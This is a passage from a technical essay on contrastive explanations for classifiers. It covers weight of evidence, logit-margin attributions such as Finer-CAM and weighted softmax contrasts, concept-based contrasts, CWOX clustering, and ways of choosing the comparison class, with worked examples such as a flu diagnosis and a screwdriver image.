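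Most modern classifiers compute class probabilities directly from the input, without computing how probable the input is under each class. Logistic regression with two classes is an easy case because its log-odds are already a sum, w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. If w₀ is the prior log-odds and the features don't interact, the weight of evidence of feature i is wᵢxᵢ. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that LIME would give the same numbers under suitable settings.

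For black-box classifiers that don't compute likelihoods, a second model estimates them. It is fitted to the classifier's own predictions instead of the true labels, because the aim is to explain the classifier. It has to be fitted only once, whereas LIME fits a new model for every prediction.

The simplest choice is Gaussian naive Bayes, which assumes that the values of each feature follow a bell curve within each class. If the curves for two classes have means μ and μ′ and the same standard deviation σ, a value x has the weight

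woe = [(x − μ′)² − (x − μ)²] / 2σ²

Suppose flu patients average 39 °C and allergy patients 37 °C, both with a standard deviation of 1 °C. A temperature of 38.5 °C has a weight of (2.25 − 0.25) / 2 = 1 in favour of flu.

The second model learns which features go with each label, and these can differ from the features the classifier uses. If a classifier looks only at fever, the patients it labels as flu will often have chills too. Under the independence assumption, the chills then get a positive weight, although the classifier ignores them. LIME would delete the chills, run the classifier again and find no change. A more elaborate second model could give the chills no weight, but only if fever happened to come before chills in the order it uses.

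Images are harder still because they have many dependent features. In 2019, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. They divided each picture into blocks of 7 by 7 pixels and estimated the likelihoods with a second neural network, which they trained on the blocks in random order to reduce the effect of any one order. In the one picture they used as an example, the blocks with the most evidence for {4, 9} against {3, 7} were in places where a 3 or a 7 would look different. They judged this by eye, and they acknowledged in their 2021 paper that the method's use for images is limited.

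In the 2021 paper, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested the estimates more systematically. They trained a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier on 1,000 artificial examples and then treated it as a black box. They fitted a second Gaussian naive Bayes model to its predictions on separate examples and compared the estimated weights with the true ones for ten test inputs. Both the estimated values and the resulting ranking of features improved with more examples and gradually worsened with more features. But the second model had the same form as the classifier, so the experiment shows how many examples the method needs when its assumptions are true, which they rarely are for a random forest or a neural network. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues caution that results may differ for other models.

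A second experiment measured robustness, or how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. For an input x₀ and an explanation E, the measure is the largest value, over nearby inputs x, of

‖E(x) − E(x₀)‖ / ‖x − x₀‖

A large value means the explanation is erratic, and a value near zero means it hardly responds to the input. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues prefer values below 1 but well above 0. They compared the weight of evidence with LIME and SHAP on standard benchmark datasets, with ten repetitions each. On all but one dataset, the weight of evidence was on average at least as close to the ideal as the other two methods. The classifier was again Gaussian naive Bayes, whose weights are smooth functions of the input, so the comparison favoured the weight of evidence. Robustness also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is correct. In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature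 Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) used the formula to test the attributions that LIME and SHAP produce.

### All the class ratios at once

The algorithm's rounds depend on how it groups the classes. Comparing every pair separately would be repetitive, because the log-odds for some pairs determine the rest. For example, adding the log-odds of flu against pneumonia to those of pneumonia against allergy gives the log-odds of flu against allergy. For D classes, D − 1 log-odds are enough, so nine cover all 45 pairs among ten classes.

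Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, use this to extend the weight of evidence to any number of classes. The simplex is the set of all possible lists of class probabilities, and the statistician John Aitchison devised a geometry for it based on log-ratios. With p₁, p₂ and p₃ for flu, pneumonia and allergy, the two coordinates are

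c₁ = (1/√2) × log (p₁ / p₂)

c₂ = √(2/3) × log (√(p₁p₂) / p₃)

The first compares flu with pneumonia, and the second compares the two of them with allergy. The formulas work for likelihoods as well as probabilities, so the prior and each finding become arrows that lead, one after another, to the classifier's output. For the flu patient they are:

| | c₁: flu against pneumonia | c₂: flu and pneumonia against allergy |
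|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.777 | −1.014 |
| Fever | 0 | 3.108 |
| Cough | 0 | 1.132 |
| No sputum | 0.777 | −0.493 |
| Posterior | 1.554 | 2.733 |

Bayes' rule can then be applied by adding arrows, each representing a finding. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that the additive form doesn't extend beyond two hypotheses, and Noé and colleagues agree that it fails when the log-ratios are treated separately. An arrow's length measures how much the finding changes the probabilities overall, and its direction shows which classes the finding favours. The arrow for fever is more than three times as long as the arrow for missing sputum (3.11 against 0.92), but it points directly away from allergy, so fever doesn't help distinguish flu from pneumonia.

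The second column resembles the algorithm's first round, but the algorithm adds the probabilities of flu and pneumonia, while c₂ takes their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Because the geometric mean involves no mixture, independent findings have the same arrows in any order, however the classes are grouped. The disadvantage is that the geometric mean isn't the probability of "flu or pneumonia". If pneumonia were almost impossible, it would be close to zero even for a patient who almost certainly had flu.

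The coordinates also don't show every pair directly. Neither column gives flu against allergy, but a program can calculate it from the two. For the missing sputum, the result is −0.05, as before. A reader who wants a foil whose comparison isn't shown needs either this calculation or different coordinates.

The same geometry can explain classifiers that have no likelihoods. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) combine it with Shapley values in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*. Their method works like SHAP, but it gives each feature one arrow that covers all the classes instead of a separate number for each class. They prove that these arrows are the only ones with three properties: they add up to the difference between the average prediction and the actual one, features that always have the same effect get the same arrow, and explanations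 combine in the same way as the classifiers they explain. The method starts from an average prediction rather than a prior, so it doesn't separate base rates from evidence as cleanly as the weight of evidence does.

One example is a classifier that identifies three species of iris from the length and width of their petals and sepals. For a *versicolor* flower, the petal measurements had the longest arrows (1.27 for width and 1.02 for length, against 0.36 and 0.28 for the sepals). The arrow for petal length was almost at right angles to the direction of *virginica*. Petal length therefore raised the probability of *versicolor* relative to *setosa* and left the relative weight of *virginica* nearly unchanged.

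A flat plot can show three classes and a three-dimensional plot can show four, but with more classes the reader must choose which comparisons to look at. For ten handwritten digits, Noé and colleagues plotted 0 against 6 on one axis and 1 against 7 and 8 on the other. They also show the arrows as bar charts, which can include all ten digits. Their calculation assumes that the features are independent and slows as the number of features grows, so for the digits they first reduced the pixels to a few summary features. The resulting explanations, such as that "feature 1" favoured the digit 2, are hard to relate to anything visible in the picture.

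## Evidence against the runner-up in neural networks

A neural network computes a logit for every class rather than storing likelihoods, and the margin between two logits equals the log-odds of the two classes. An explanation can therefore divide up this margin instead of a single logit. Evidence for the predicted class over the foil raises the margin, and evidence for the foil lowers it.

Dividing a single logit among the features can mislead, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, show this with a linear classifier, where each logit is a weighted sum of the features. Adding 10 to one feature's weight for every class changes all the logits by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. An attribution for any one class now gives that feature a very different score, but an attribution of the margin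 doesn't change because the extra 10 cancels out.

### Subtracting before or after clipping

Many attribution methods for neural networks start from the gradient, which measures how fast an output changes as each feature changes. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients:

∇(z_a − z_b) = ∇z_a − ∇z_b

Here z_a is the logit of the predicted class and z_b the logit of the foil. Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, has the same property. It starts from a baseline input, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input and averages the gradient along the way. For an output F and a feature with value xᵢ and baseline value xᵢ′, the attribution is

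IGᵢ(F) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dt

where the derivative is taken at the point x′ + t(x − x′). F appears only inside a derivative and an integral, and both of these turn a difference into a difference. So

IGᵢ(z_a − z_b) = IGᵢ(z_a) − IGᵢ(z_b)

and anyone who already has the two attributions can simply subtract them. The results for all the features add up to the margin for the actual input minus the margin for the baseline. The baseline's margin occupies the place that the prior had in the weight of evidence, but it is only the network's preference when it sees a black image. It doesn't measure how common the two classes are.

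Subtracting the two maps no longer works once a program has altered them. Grad-CAM, for example, uses the network's feature maps, which are grids showing where each learned feature occurs in the picture. It multiplies each feature map by the average gradient of the class's logit, adds up the results and replaces negative values with zero. The table shows how this clipping affects four regions of an invented picture.

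| Region | Score for class A | Score for class B | True difference | Difference after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | +2 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

Region 3 counts against both classes but much more strongly against B, so it favors A over B. Clipping removes this contribution, and only region 1 keeps its correct value.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, solve this by subtracting before clipping. They also explain why Grad-CAM heatmaps of similar classes look so alike. When Grad-CAM works on the last layer before the logits, its multipliers are proportional to the classifier's weights for the class, and most classes have a few near neighbours with very similar weights. For example, the blue grosbeak and the grandala are both blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. Grad-CAM highlighted the body for both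 species, while Finer-CAM highlighted the wings. Finer-CAM needed only the network's weights for the grandala, not a picture of one. Subtracting finished heatmaps instead gave noisy results.

Finer-CAM multiplies the foil's logit by a "comparison strength", which is 0.6 by default. This means it doesn't quite explain the margin, since

z_a − 0.6 z_b = 0.4 z_a + 0.6 (z_a − z_b)

40% of the default map explains the predicted class alone. A strength of 1 would give the pure margin, and 0 ordinary Grad-CAM.

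The highlighted features also depend on the choice of foil. For one yellow bird, Grad-CAM highlighted the neck and chest, although the three most similar species, according to the network, are partly yellow too. Comparing the bird with each of them in turn highlighted the wing, the head and the back. Finer-CAM normally averages three such comparisons, so its final map may contain features that separate the bird from only one of the three species.

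### Explaining a probability already involves the other classes

Zintgraf and colleagues had found that maps for the logits of three kinds of elephant looked alike, while maps for their probabilities differed. The reason lies in the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the total. In logarithms,

log p_a = z_a − log Σ exp(z_k)

where the sum covers all the classes. Taking the gradient gives

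∇log p_a = ∇z_a − Σ p_k ∇z_k

This sum still includes the predicted class. Taking that term out leaves (1 − p_a)∇z_a, minus a sum over the other classes alone. Dividing everything by 1 − p_a, and putting the same factor in front to compensate, gives

∇log p_a = (1 − p_a) × [∇z_a − Σ (p_k / (1 − p_a)) ∇z_k]

where the sum now leaves out class a. The fractions p_k / (1 − p_a) add up to one, so the bracket contains the gradient of the predicted class's logit minus a weighted average of the gradients of all the others. Each of the other classes counts in proportion to its share of the remaining probability.

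For the screwdriver, syringe has 0.38 of the remaining 0.51 probability, or about 75%. An explanation of the probability of "screwdriver" therefore mostly explains why the network gave it a higher probability than "syringe". For the flu patient, a network with the same probabilities would give pneumonia about 90% of the weight. But if a network gives its predicted class 0.90 and spreads the rest over hundreds of classes, with only 0.02 for the runner-up, the runner-up gets 20% of the weight.

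Even a weight of 75% doesn't make the two explanations interchangeable. The earlier breakdown of the screwdriver's logits used invented contributions from the handle and the shaft. Suppose in addition that the remaining classes, averaged by their probabilities, get 3.00 from each part:

| | Screwdriver's logit alone | Screwdriver against syringe | Screwdriver against all other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
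| Handle | 5.25 | +0.75 | +1.13 |
| Shaft | 5.00 | −0.50 | +0.14 |

The last column weights "syringe" at 75% and the rest at 25%. The shaft favours "syringe" over "screwdriver", but it favours "screwdriver" over everything else by enough to make the total slightly positive. Someone who saw only the last column would not learn that the shaft was why the network nearly chose "syringe".

The factor 1 − p_a is the same for every feature, so it changes only the overall brightness of a single heatmap. It matters when gradients from many predictions are added together, because predictions with p_a close to 1 then contribute almost nothing to the sum. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, encountered this problem while tracing a language model's answers back to its training documents. They removed the factor by using the gradient of the log-odds,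 which is the bracket in the formula above. In one example, the document containing the relevant fact rose from 582nd of 1,000 to first.

Wang and Wang turned the softmax formula into a general way of making explanations contrastive. They compared three versions:

- The max version subtracts the attribution for the most probable other class, so it explains the margin over the runner-up.
- The mean version subtracts the plain average of the attributions for all the other classes.
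- The weighted version subtracts the average with the softmax weights.

For several gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM without its clipping, the weighted contrastive explanation is provably proportional to the explanation of the probability itself. A program can therefore compute it in one pass through the network, without explaining each class separately.

The mean version was nearly useless because its heatmaps were almost the same as those with no contrast at all. With 200 species of birds, each of the other species has a weight of only 1/199, and their effects largely cancel out. The max version ignores every class below second place. In one photograph, the network gave probabilities of 0.484 to the groove-billed ani, 0.251 to the fish crow and 0.182 to the shiny cowbird. The bird's head supported the ani, but it supported the cowbird even more. The weighted version showed this,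 but the max version did not because it compared the ani only with the crow.

The weighted version of Grad-CAM can give very different results from the ordinary one. In one example, the network misclassified a black-footed albatross as a northern fulmar, with probabilities of 0.731 for the fulmar and 0.221 for the albatross. Wang and Wang blurred the pixels that each explanation marked as evidence against the albatross, which should have raised the albatross's probability. It fell below 0.05 with ordinary Grad-CAM and rose to 0.835 with the weighted version.

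Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the main experiments and got similar numbers after correcting an error in one of the original equations. They also made the method work on vision transformers. Their heatmaps, however, had much larger areas of negative evidence than the originals, probably because the original paper didn't explain how it coloured them. The size of a red or blue patch in such a heatmap may therefore depend as much on the plotting as on the network.

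Integrated Gradients needs more care than plain gradients. Wang and Wang argue for the equivalence only in ReLU networks without bias terms, where the integrated gradient of a logit reduces to the gradient times the input. Even there, the class probabilities change along the path from the baseline to the input, so integrating the gradient of a probability combines logit gradients under changing weights. The class that is runner-up at the input may have ranked much lower at the baseline. Attributing the margin avoids this because each logit's weight stays fixed along the path.

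Programmers often build classifiers without the final softmax step and then apply an explanation tool to the output. The tool then explains a logit, even if its inventors meant it to explain a probability. Wang and Wang found this confusion in popular software, so a reader who sees a heatmap labelled "screwdriver" needs to know whether it explains the logit or the probability.

### Multiplying and projecting instead of subtracting

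*SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) combines the attributions for two classes by multiplying them instead of subtracting one from the other. It multiplies the heatmap for the predicted class by an inverted heatmap for the foil, which is bright wherever the foil's original heatmap is dark. This leaves only regions that matter for the predicted class but not for the foil. The user picks the foil, for instance by asking why a bird is a cardinal rather than a summer tanager.

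The two heatmaps of similar birds overlap so much that this product is still blurry. Wang and Vasconcelos therefore multiply it by a third map, which shows the regions that make the classification easy:

SCOUT map = map for predicted class × (highest value in foil's map − foil's map) × map for confidence

The confidence score can be the highest class probability, a measure of how concentrated the probabilities are, or the output of a second network that estimates how easy the picture is to classify. Using the second network gave the best results in the reported tests, but part of the explanation then describes that network instead of the classifier.

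Without its confidence map, SCOUT would give the screwdriver's handle 5.25 × (5.50 − 4.50) = 5.25 and its shaft 5.00 × (5.50 − 5.50) = 0. This correctly picks out the handle, but it makes the shaft look irrelevant when it favours the syringe. Swapping the classes shows the shaft's evidence for the syringe, with a value of 1.38. SCOUT does make this second map, but on a picture of the foil class, and it shows the two pictures side by side. Wang and Vasconcelos call the pair a counterfactual explanation, although neither picture has been changed to alter a prediction. The products also don't add up to the margin, so a user can't tell from them how close the decision was. In the deletion tests of Xie and colleagues, multiplying by an inverse map did worse than subtracting.

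Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, work inside the network, on classifiers of text. Just before it computes the logits, such a network has turned the text into a list of numbers, h. It multiplies h by a list of weights for each class to get that class's logit. Let d be the weights of the predicted class minus those of the foil. The margin is then d · h, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The contrastive part of h is its projection onto d:

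C(h) = (d · h / d · d) × d

Changing the hidden vector h in a direction at right angles to d, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, changes both logits by the same amount, so it can't affect the choice between them. For example, a network might have only two hidden features, with weights (3, 2) for "dentist" and (1, 2) for "surgeon". If a biography gives h = (2, 5), the logits are 16 and 12. Here d is (2, 0), so projecting h onto d keeps (2, 0) and drops the second feature, which added 10 to both logits. The logits become 6 and 2, and the margin is still 4.

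One of their examples is a biography of a man who works at a medical centre and specialises in oral and maxillofacial surgery. Almost any medical word helps to explain why a classifier labels him a dentist rather than an accountant, but it takes something more specific to explain why he is a dentist rather than a surgeon. To find which words matter, Jacovi and colleagues mask a phrase and measure how far the predicted class's share of the two probabilities falls:

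p_a / (p_a + p_b) before masking − p_a / (p_a + p_b) after masking

This share depends only on the margin, which the projection doesn't change, so it is the same with or without the projection. The projection shows which part of the representation decides between two classes, and the masking connects that part to the words.

The same measure can rank the foils for a given feature. Jacovi and colleagues tested a network that classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Such networks tend to predict "implies" when the first sentence contains all the words of the second. Removing the information about shared words lowered the share of "implies" by 0.433 against "neutral", but by only 0.006 against "contradicts". The network therefore used the shared words to rule out "neutral" but hardly at all to rule out "contradicts", a difference that an attribution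 for "implies" alone would not have shown.

Bandstra, Curtis and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining machine-learning models for gamma-ray detection and identification*, also use a projection, but they apply it to finished attributions. Their network identifies radioactive materials from a spectrum, which records how many gamma rays arrive at each energy. They treat the attribution φ₁ for the predicted material and the attribution φ₂ for the runner-up as two arrows and keep only what distinguishes their directions:

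contrast = (φ₂ · φ₁ / φ₁ · φ₁) × φ₁ − φ₂

Suppose two features have attributions (3, 1) for the predicted class and (2, 2) for the runner-up. The first fraction is 8/10, so the contrast is 0.8 × (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (0.4, −1.2). Plain subtraction gives (1, −1). Under both methods, the first feature favours the predicted class and the second favours the runner-up, but subtraction makes them equally important, while the projection makes the second three times as important as the first.

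Subtraction is the more defensible description of the decision. Its results add up to the difference between the two totals, which is zero here. The projected values add up to −0.8, which doesn't correspond to any quantity in the network. The projection also ignores differences in overall strength. If every part of a spectrum supported the predicted material twice as strongly as the runner-up, the projection would be zero everywhere, even though the whole spectrum favoured the prediction.

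The projection can still reveal useful details. In one case, the network gave iodine-131 a probability of 88.5% and barium-133 9.0%. Their main peaks, at 364 and 356 kiloelectronvolts (keV), are too close together for the detector to separate, and the attributions for the two isotopes looked much alike. The contrast highlighted the region from 600 to 650 keV, where iodine has another peak and barium has none. It also showed that a slight excess between 250 and 300 keV counted in favour of barium, which has stronger lines around there.

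In another case, the network misclassified xenon-133 as thallium-201. The contrast was strongly negative between 90 and 100 keV, which Bandstra and colleagues took to mean that the spectrum had less radiation there than the network associated with xenon. They suspected that shielding around the source had distorted the spectrum and suggested that examples like this could guide the collection of more training data. They made these attributions with SHAP, which hides random parts of the spectrum. The contrasts were clearest when they hid the same parts for both materials, because the random errors in the two attributions could then cancel out.

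### Contrasting concepts instead of pixels

A heatmap can show that a network looked at a dog's head without showing what it found there. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, divide the margin among visual concepts, such as a texture or a part of the body, which a program extracts from the network automatically. Their method, published in July 2026, has four steps:

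1. Run pictures of the predicted class through the network and record the activations (the numbers it computes) just before the final layer.
2. Find ten recurring patterns such that adding them together in different amounts, none of them negative, approximately reproduces the activations. These patterns are the concepts.
3. For a new picture, work out how much of each concept it contains.
4. Apply Integrated Gradients to the margin, with the amounts of the concepts as the features and a picture containing none of them as the baseline.

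If only a linear layer follows, as at the end of most image classifiers, the integral in the last step reduces to a multiplication. A concept's importance is then the amount of it in the image times d · v, where v is the concept's pattern and d is again the difference between the two classes' weights. If v is at right angles to d, the concept has zero importance, however much of it the image contains.

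The attribution of the difference between two logits equals the difference between their attributions, so each concept's importance is the sum of two parts, P and Q. P is the amount the concept adds to the predicted class's logit, and Q is the amount it subtracts from the foil's logit. If a concept raises the foil's logit, Q is negative. The screwdriver's handle would have a P of 5.25 and a Q of −4.50, which add up to 0.75. A concept with a P of 0.75 and a Q of zero would have the same total, but it would be evidence only for the screwdriver, whereas most of the handle's contribution is shared by both classes.

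Visser and colleagues tested this on beagles and English foxhounds, two breeds that their network often confuses. Of the ten beagle concepts, number 9 was important for recognising beagles in general but mattered much less for telling them from foxhounds. Concept 2 was evidence for the foxhound, although it came from pictures of beagles. An ordinary explanation of "beagle" would have presented both concepts as reasons for the label. Several important concepts had a large P and a large negative Q, so they mainly showed that the animal was a hound, or at least a dog.

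The network tells beagles from Rhodesian ridgebacks more easily than from foxhounds. With the ridgeback as the foil, concept 9 clearly favoured the beagle, and so did more of the other concepts. Some of these raised the beagle's logit and barely affected the ridgeback's. The network may confuse beagles with foxhounds more often because fewer of its concepts separate those two breeds.

The ten patterns reproduce the activations only approximately, so Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of the scores, though their deletion tests supported the concepts' order and direction. All the concepts come from the predicted class, so if foxhounds have a distinctive feature that beagles lack, the ten concepts may not include it, and then its absence can't be part of the explanation. A person still has to look at sample pictures to decide what "concept 2" is.

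*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) describes a simpler way of contrasting concepts. To explain why a picture shows a teapot rather than a vase, a program finds the vase picture that the network represents most similarly. It lists the most relevant concepts in each picture and removes the ones they share. The explanation is that the teapot picture has some concepts, such as a spout, and lacks others found in the vase picture.

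This compares two pictures, as in Miller's question about two real patients, while the margin compares two classes for the same picture. Crossing out shared concepts also loses information, because a concept in both pictures may still favour the teapot. The lists can be long, too. The typical explanation had about 17 concepts even when the program used only those that made up the strongest quarter of the total relevance.

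### When the runner-up is a different object

All of these methods need a foil, but the runner-up sometimes names a different object from the one the top class names. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a photograph shows a cello on the right and a guitar on the left. The network gave "cello" a probability of 0.839. The runner-up was "acoustic guitar" with 0.081, followed by "banjo" with 0.036, "violin" with 0.021 and "electric guitar" with 0.008.

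People looking at the cello wouldn't mistake it for a guitar. Evidence for "cello" over "acoustic guitar" mostly shows where the cello is in the picture. The main competitor for that part of the picture is "violin", which ranks fourth. Explaining the probability of "cello" instead doesn't help much, because half of the remaining probability belongs to "acoustic guitar" and only 13% to "violin".

The explanation is correct in that the cello and the guitar do compete, because the network has to choose a single label. But few people would ask the question it answers.

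Xie and colleagues instead group the labels before comparing them. They call their method contrastive whole-output explanation, or CWOX, because it explains all the leading classes and not only the first. To learn which classes the network tends to confuse, the method runs the network on its training images and lists the most probable labels for each. It then clusters labels that often appear on the same lists, much as topic models group words that occur in the same documents. Xie and colleagues had considered grouping labels whose heatmaps overlap, but found it hard to set an overlap threshold that worked in every case.

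The clusters group classes that the network confuses, which may not belong to the same dictionary category. "Screwdriver" and "syringe" are far apart in WordNet, the database of word meanings behind the network's list of labels, but they are close together here because they look alike. For the photograph of the instruments, the program finds one cluster with the cello and violin and another with the two guitars and the banjo.

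CWOX then makes its comparisons in two stages. It first contrasts the clusters, treating each as a single class whose probability is the sum of its members' probabilities:

Map for a cluster = map of that cluster − map of all the other clusters

It clips the negative values, and the remaining area shows which part of the picture the cluster refers to. Within that area, it contrasts each class with the rest of its cluster:

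Map for a class = map of that class − map of the other classes in its cluster

It also clips these values. In the example, the first stage assigned the right side of the picture to the cello and the violin and the left side to the other instruments. In the second stage, the bottom of the instrument's body favoured "cello" over "violin", while the middle of the strings favoured "violin". On the left side, the lower body supported "acoustic guitar", the bridge supported "banjo" and the strings supported "electric guitar". When Xie and colleagues skipped the first stage and contrasted each class with all the others at once, the maps were less informative and did worse in deletion tests.

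The two stages resemble the rounds in which Alvarez-Melis and colleagues rule out classes, but their algorithm follows only the predicted class and discards the rest, whereas CWOX also explains the guitars. CWOX has no separate prior, however, so a user can't tell whether "violin" scored lower because of what is in the picture or because the network was trained on fewer violins. CWOX also subtracts finished maps, so with standard Grad-CAM, clipping can distort the maps before they are subtracted.

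Some clusters contain labels for different objects that appear together. Computer mice and keyboards are often in the same photographs, so the network often lists both labels, and CWOX puts them in one cluster. Xie and colleagues treat the pair as one composite object. The second stage then separates the mouse from the keyboard, which again mostly shows where each one is. CWOX can also put labels that a user might want to compare in different clusters. In the musical instruments example, someone who expected "acoustic guitar" would see the cello contrasted with the violin, and those two together contrasted with a group of three instruments, but never the cello with the acoustic guitar.

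## The case for letting the person choose the alternative

Someone who expected "acoustic guitar" learns little from evidence that the picture shows a cello rather than a violin. The same can happen with the flu patient if the doctor expected an allergy, the most common of the three illnesses. An explanation against the runner-up, pneumonia, correctly cites the absence of sputum, but this finding very slightly favours an allergy over flu. The doctor needs to hear about the fever and the cough, which count strongly against an allergy but don't separate flu from pneumonia.

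The flu example is adapted from *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018), in which the patient has a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills. The paper's method searches for whatever separates an input from the "closest" class it doesn't belong to, and the classifier determines which class is closest. Critics of this approach want the person to choose the class used for comparison.

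Jacovi and colleagues point out that people often read an explanation as contrastive without saying so, and may have a different foil in mind from the one it addresses. This mismatch can easily go unnoticed. A heading such as "flu rather than pneumonia" at least lets a doctor see when the comparison is the wrong one.

Defenders of the runner-up can reply that it needs no input, so a program can prepare an explanation for every patient without interrupting anybody. They can also say that it shows where the classifier is uncertain. If the patient doesn't have flu, the classifier's probabilities make pneumonia about ten times as likely as an allergy, so perhaps the doctor should hear about pneumonia anyway. This is a good reason to mention the runner-up, but the doctor would still not know why the classifier chose flu over an allergy.

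*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, compares the two foils on a task with seven possible answers. The model's second-best answer matched the alternative that a typical person would probably choose 63% of the time, while picking at random from the other six answers would match about 17% of the time. The runner-up is therefore a reasonable guess at what people expect, but it was wrong in more than a third of cases.

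A program can ask for the person's alternative, try to predict it, or let the person examine one hypothesis after another.

### Asking for the alternative

Koopman and Renooij (2021), in *Persuasive Contrastive Explanations for Bayesian Networks*, let the user name the foil. A Bayesian network is a model that stores how a set of variables depend on one another and calculates the probability of one of them from the values of others. The user asks "why t instead of t′?", where t is the most probable outcome given the evidence and t′ is the outcome the user expected. The answer has two parts:

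- A sufficient explanation is a set of observed findings that guarantees t, whatever the values of the other findings. No smaller part of the set may do the same.
- A counterfactual explanation is a set of changed findings that gives t′ when everything else stays as observed. Again, no smaller part of the set may be enough.

The first part is there to persuade the user that t is correct, and the second explains what t′ would have required.

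To find both, the program starts from the actual findings and changes one at a time, then two at a time, and so on. For the flu patient and a doctor who expected an allergy, it has to try only five of the eight possible combinations:

| Findings changed | Predicted class |
|---|---|
| None | Flu |
| Cough | Flu |
| Sputum | Pneumonia |
| Fever | Allergy |
| Cough and sputum | Pneumonia |

If the patient has a fever and no sputum, the program predicts flu with or without a cough, so these two findings are sufficient. Neither is sufficient alone, because changing the other one changes the prediction. Removing only the fever changes the prediction to allergy, the expected class. The program can then skip the remaining three combinations of changes, which can't be minimal because they all include removing the fever. The doctor learns both which findings are enough for flu and which change would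 have led to allergy.

Only the second part of this answer depends on the foil. A doctor who had expected pneumonia would get the same sufficient explanation, followed by "with sputum, the program would have predicted pneumonia". The first part includes the lack of sputum to rule out pneumonia, which the doctor who expected an allergy hadn't asked about. The cough is fairly strong evidence against an allergy, but neither part mentions it because changing it alone doesn't alter the prediction.

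Findings with more than two values make the answer longer. Koopman and Renooij use a network for diagnosing heart disease in newborns, with six possible diseases and four findings. The network predicted pulmonary atresia, a blocked valve, and the user expected transposition of the great arteries. There was one sufficient explanation, that the heart's left ventricle was enlarged and the X-ray showed too little blood in the lungs. There were four counterfactual explanations, the simplest being an X-ray that showed too much blood in the lungs, and the longest changed three findings. The search tried 39 of the 60 possible combinations. Koopman and Renooij suggest showing the user the shortest explanations, or using the network's probabilities to select some.

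The method works for any classifier with a small number of findings, each with a limited set of values. But in the worst case, the program has to examine every subset of the findings. Twenty findings have more than a million subsets, and even a single calculation in a large Bayesian network can be slow.

Asking also makes more work for the user, who must stop to enter an alternative and, if they have none in mind, invent one first. In the 628-person experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who had to give their own answer first felt less competent and less free than those who saw a predicted foil straight away.

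### Predicting the alternative

To avoid asking, Buçinca and colleagues train a second model to predict what people would choose. Their task is to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Each pairing of a person x with an exercise y gets a list of numbers, g(x, y), which measure whether the exercise is too hard or too easy and how well it matches the person's goals and preferences. The score of an exercise is a weighted sum of these numbers:

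score = w · g(x, y)

The AI and the model of human choice use the same formula with different weights. The AI's weights come from a specialist in human movement, who ranked exercises for 12 fictional people. The human weights come from the choices of 20 laypeople, who made five each. Each choice showed a preference for one exercise over six others, which gave 600 comparisons in total. A linear classifier learned to predict the preferred exercise in each pair, and its coefficients became the human weights.

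The foil is the exercise with the highest score under the human weights, leaving out the one that the AI recommends. The program then subtracts one exercise's terms from the other's, using the AI's weights for both:

differenceᵢ = wᵢ × gᵢ(x, recommended exercise) − wᵢ × gᵢ(x, foil)

This is the same subtraction that divides up the margin of a linear classifier, and features with no difference drop out.

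In one example, Natalie is 62, does little exercise and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates, while the human model predicts that people would choose resistance training. According to the contrastive explanation, resistance training may be better for building muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation also mentions that pilates is gentle, takes place indoors and is often done in groups, but the contrastive one does not treat these as differences from resistance training. The language model GPT-4 writes the text from the two exercises and the list of differences, which the program supplies. Buçinca and colleagues checked the explanations and found that GPT-4 occasionally mixed up indoor and outdoor preferences.

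The human weights only select the foil, so the explanation gives no reason why somebody might have preferred resistance training. If people choose it because they overlook Natalie's wish for flexibility, they have to work that out for themselves.

The prediction can also be wrong. On comparisons held out from its training, the human model was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants often disagreed with one another, so no single foil could suit them all. The model also makes fewer mistakes than the people it is supposed to imitate. Its top choice matched that of the specialist's model for 60% of new fictional people, while participants chose the best exercise only 30% of the time. When the two models agree, the program uses the human model's second choice as the foil, which is an exercise the model doesn't predict people will pick.

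A wrong foil may influence the reader's decision. In the experiment, people who rejected the AI's recommendation chose the foil more often when the screen showed it, even if the program had picked it at random. Buçinca and colleagues suggest training a separate model for each user. They also suggest that in medicine, the foil could be the treatment that official guidelines recommend, which would need no model of the doctor. A clinic without such guidelines could train a model on its doctors' past diagnoses. If that model predicted "allergy" for the flu patient, the program would cite the fever and the cough to explain why it chose flu instead.

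Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, predict the foil without any data on people's choices. Their program explains the actions of a smart home, which follows rules such as "turn on the fan if the room is above 25 °C and someone is in it". To guess which rule a user expected, it gives each rule up to four scores:

- how similar its conditions are to those of the rule that ran
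- whether the user created it
- how often it has run
- how often the program has explained it to the user before

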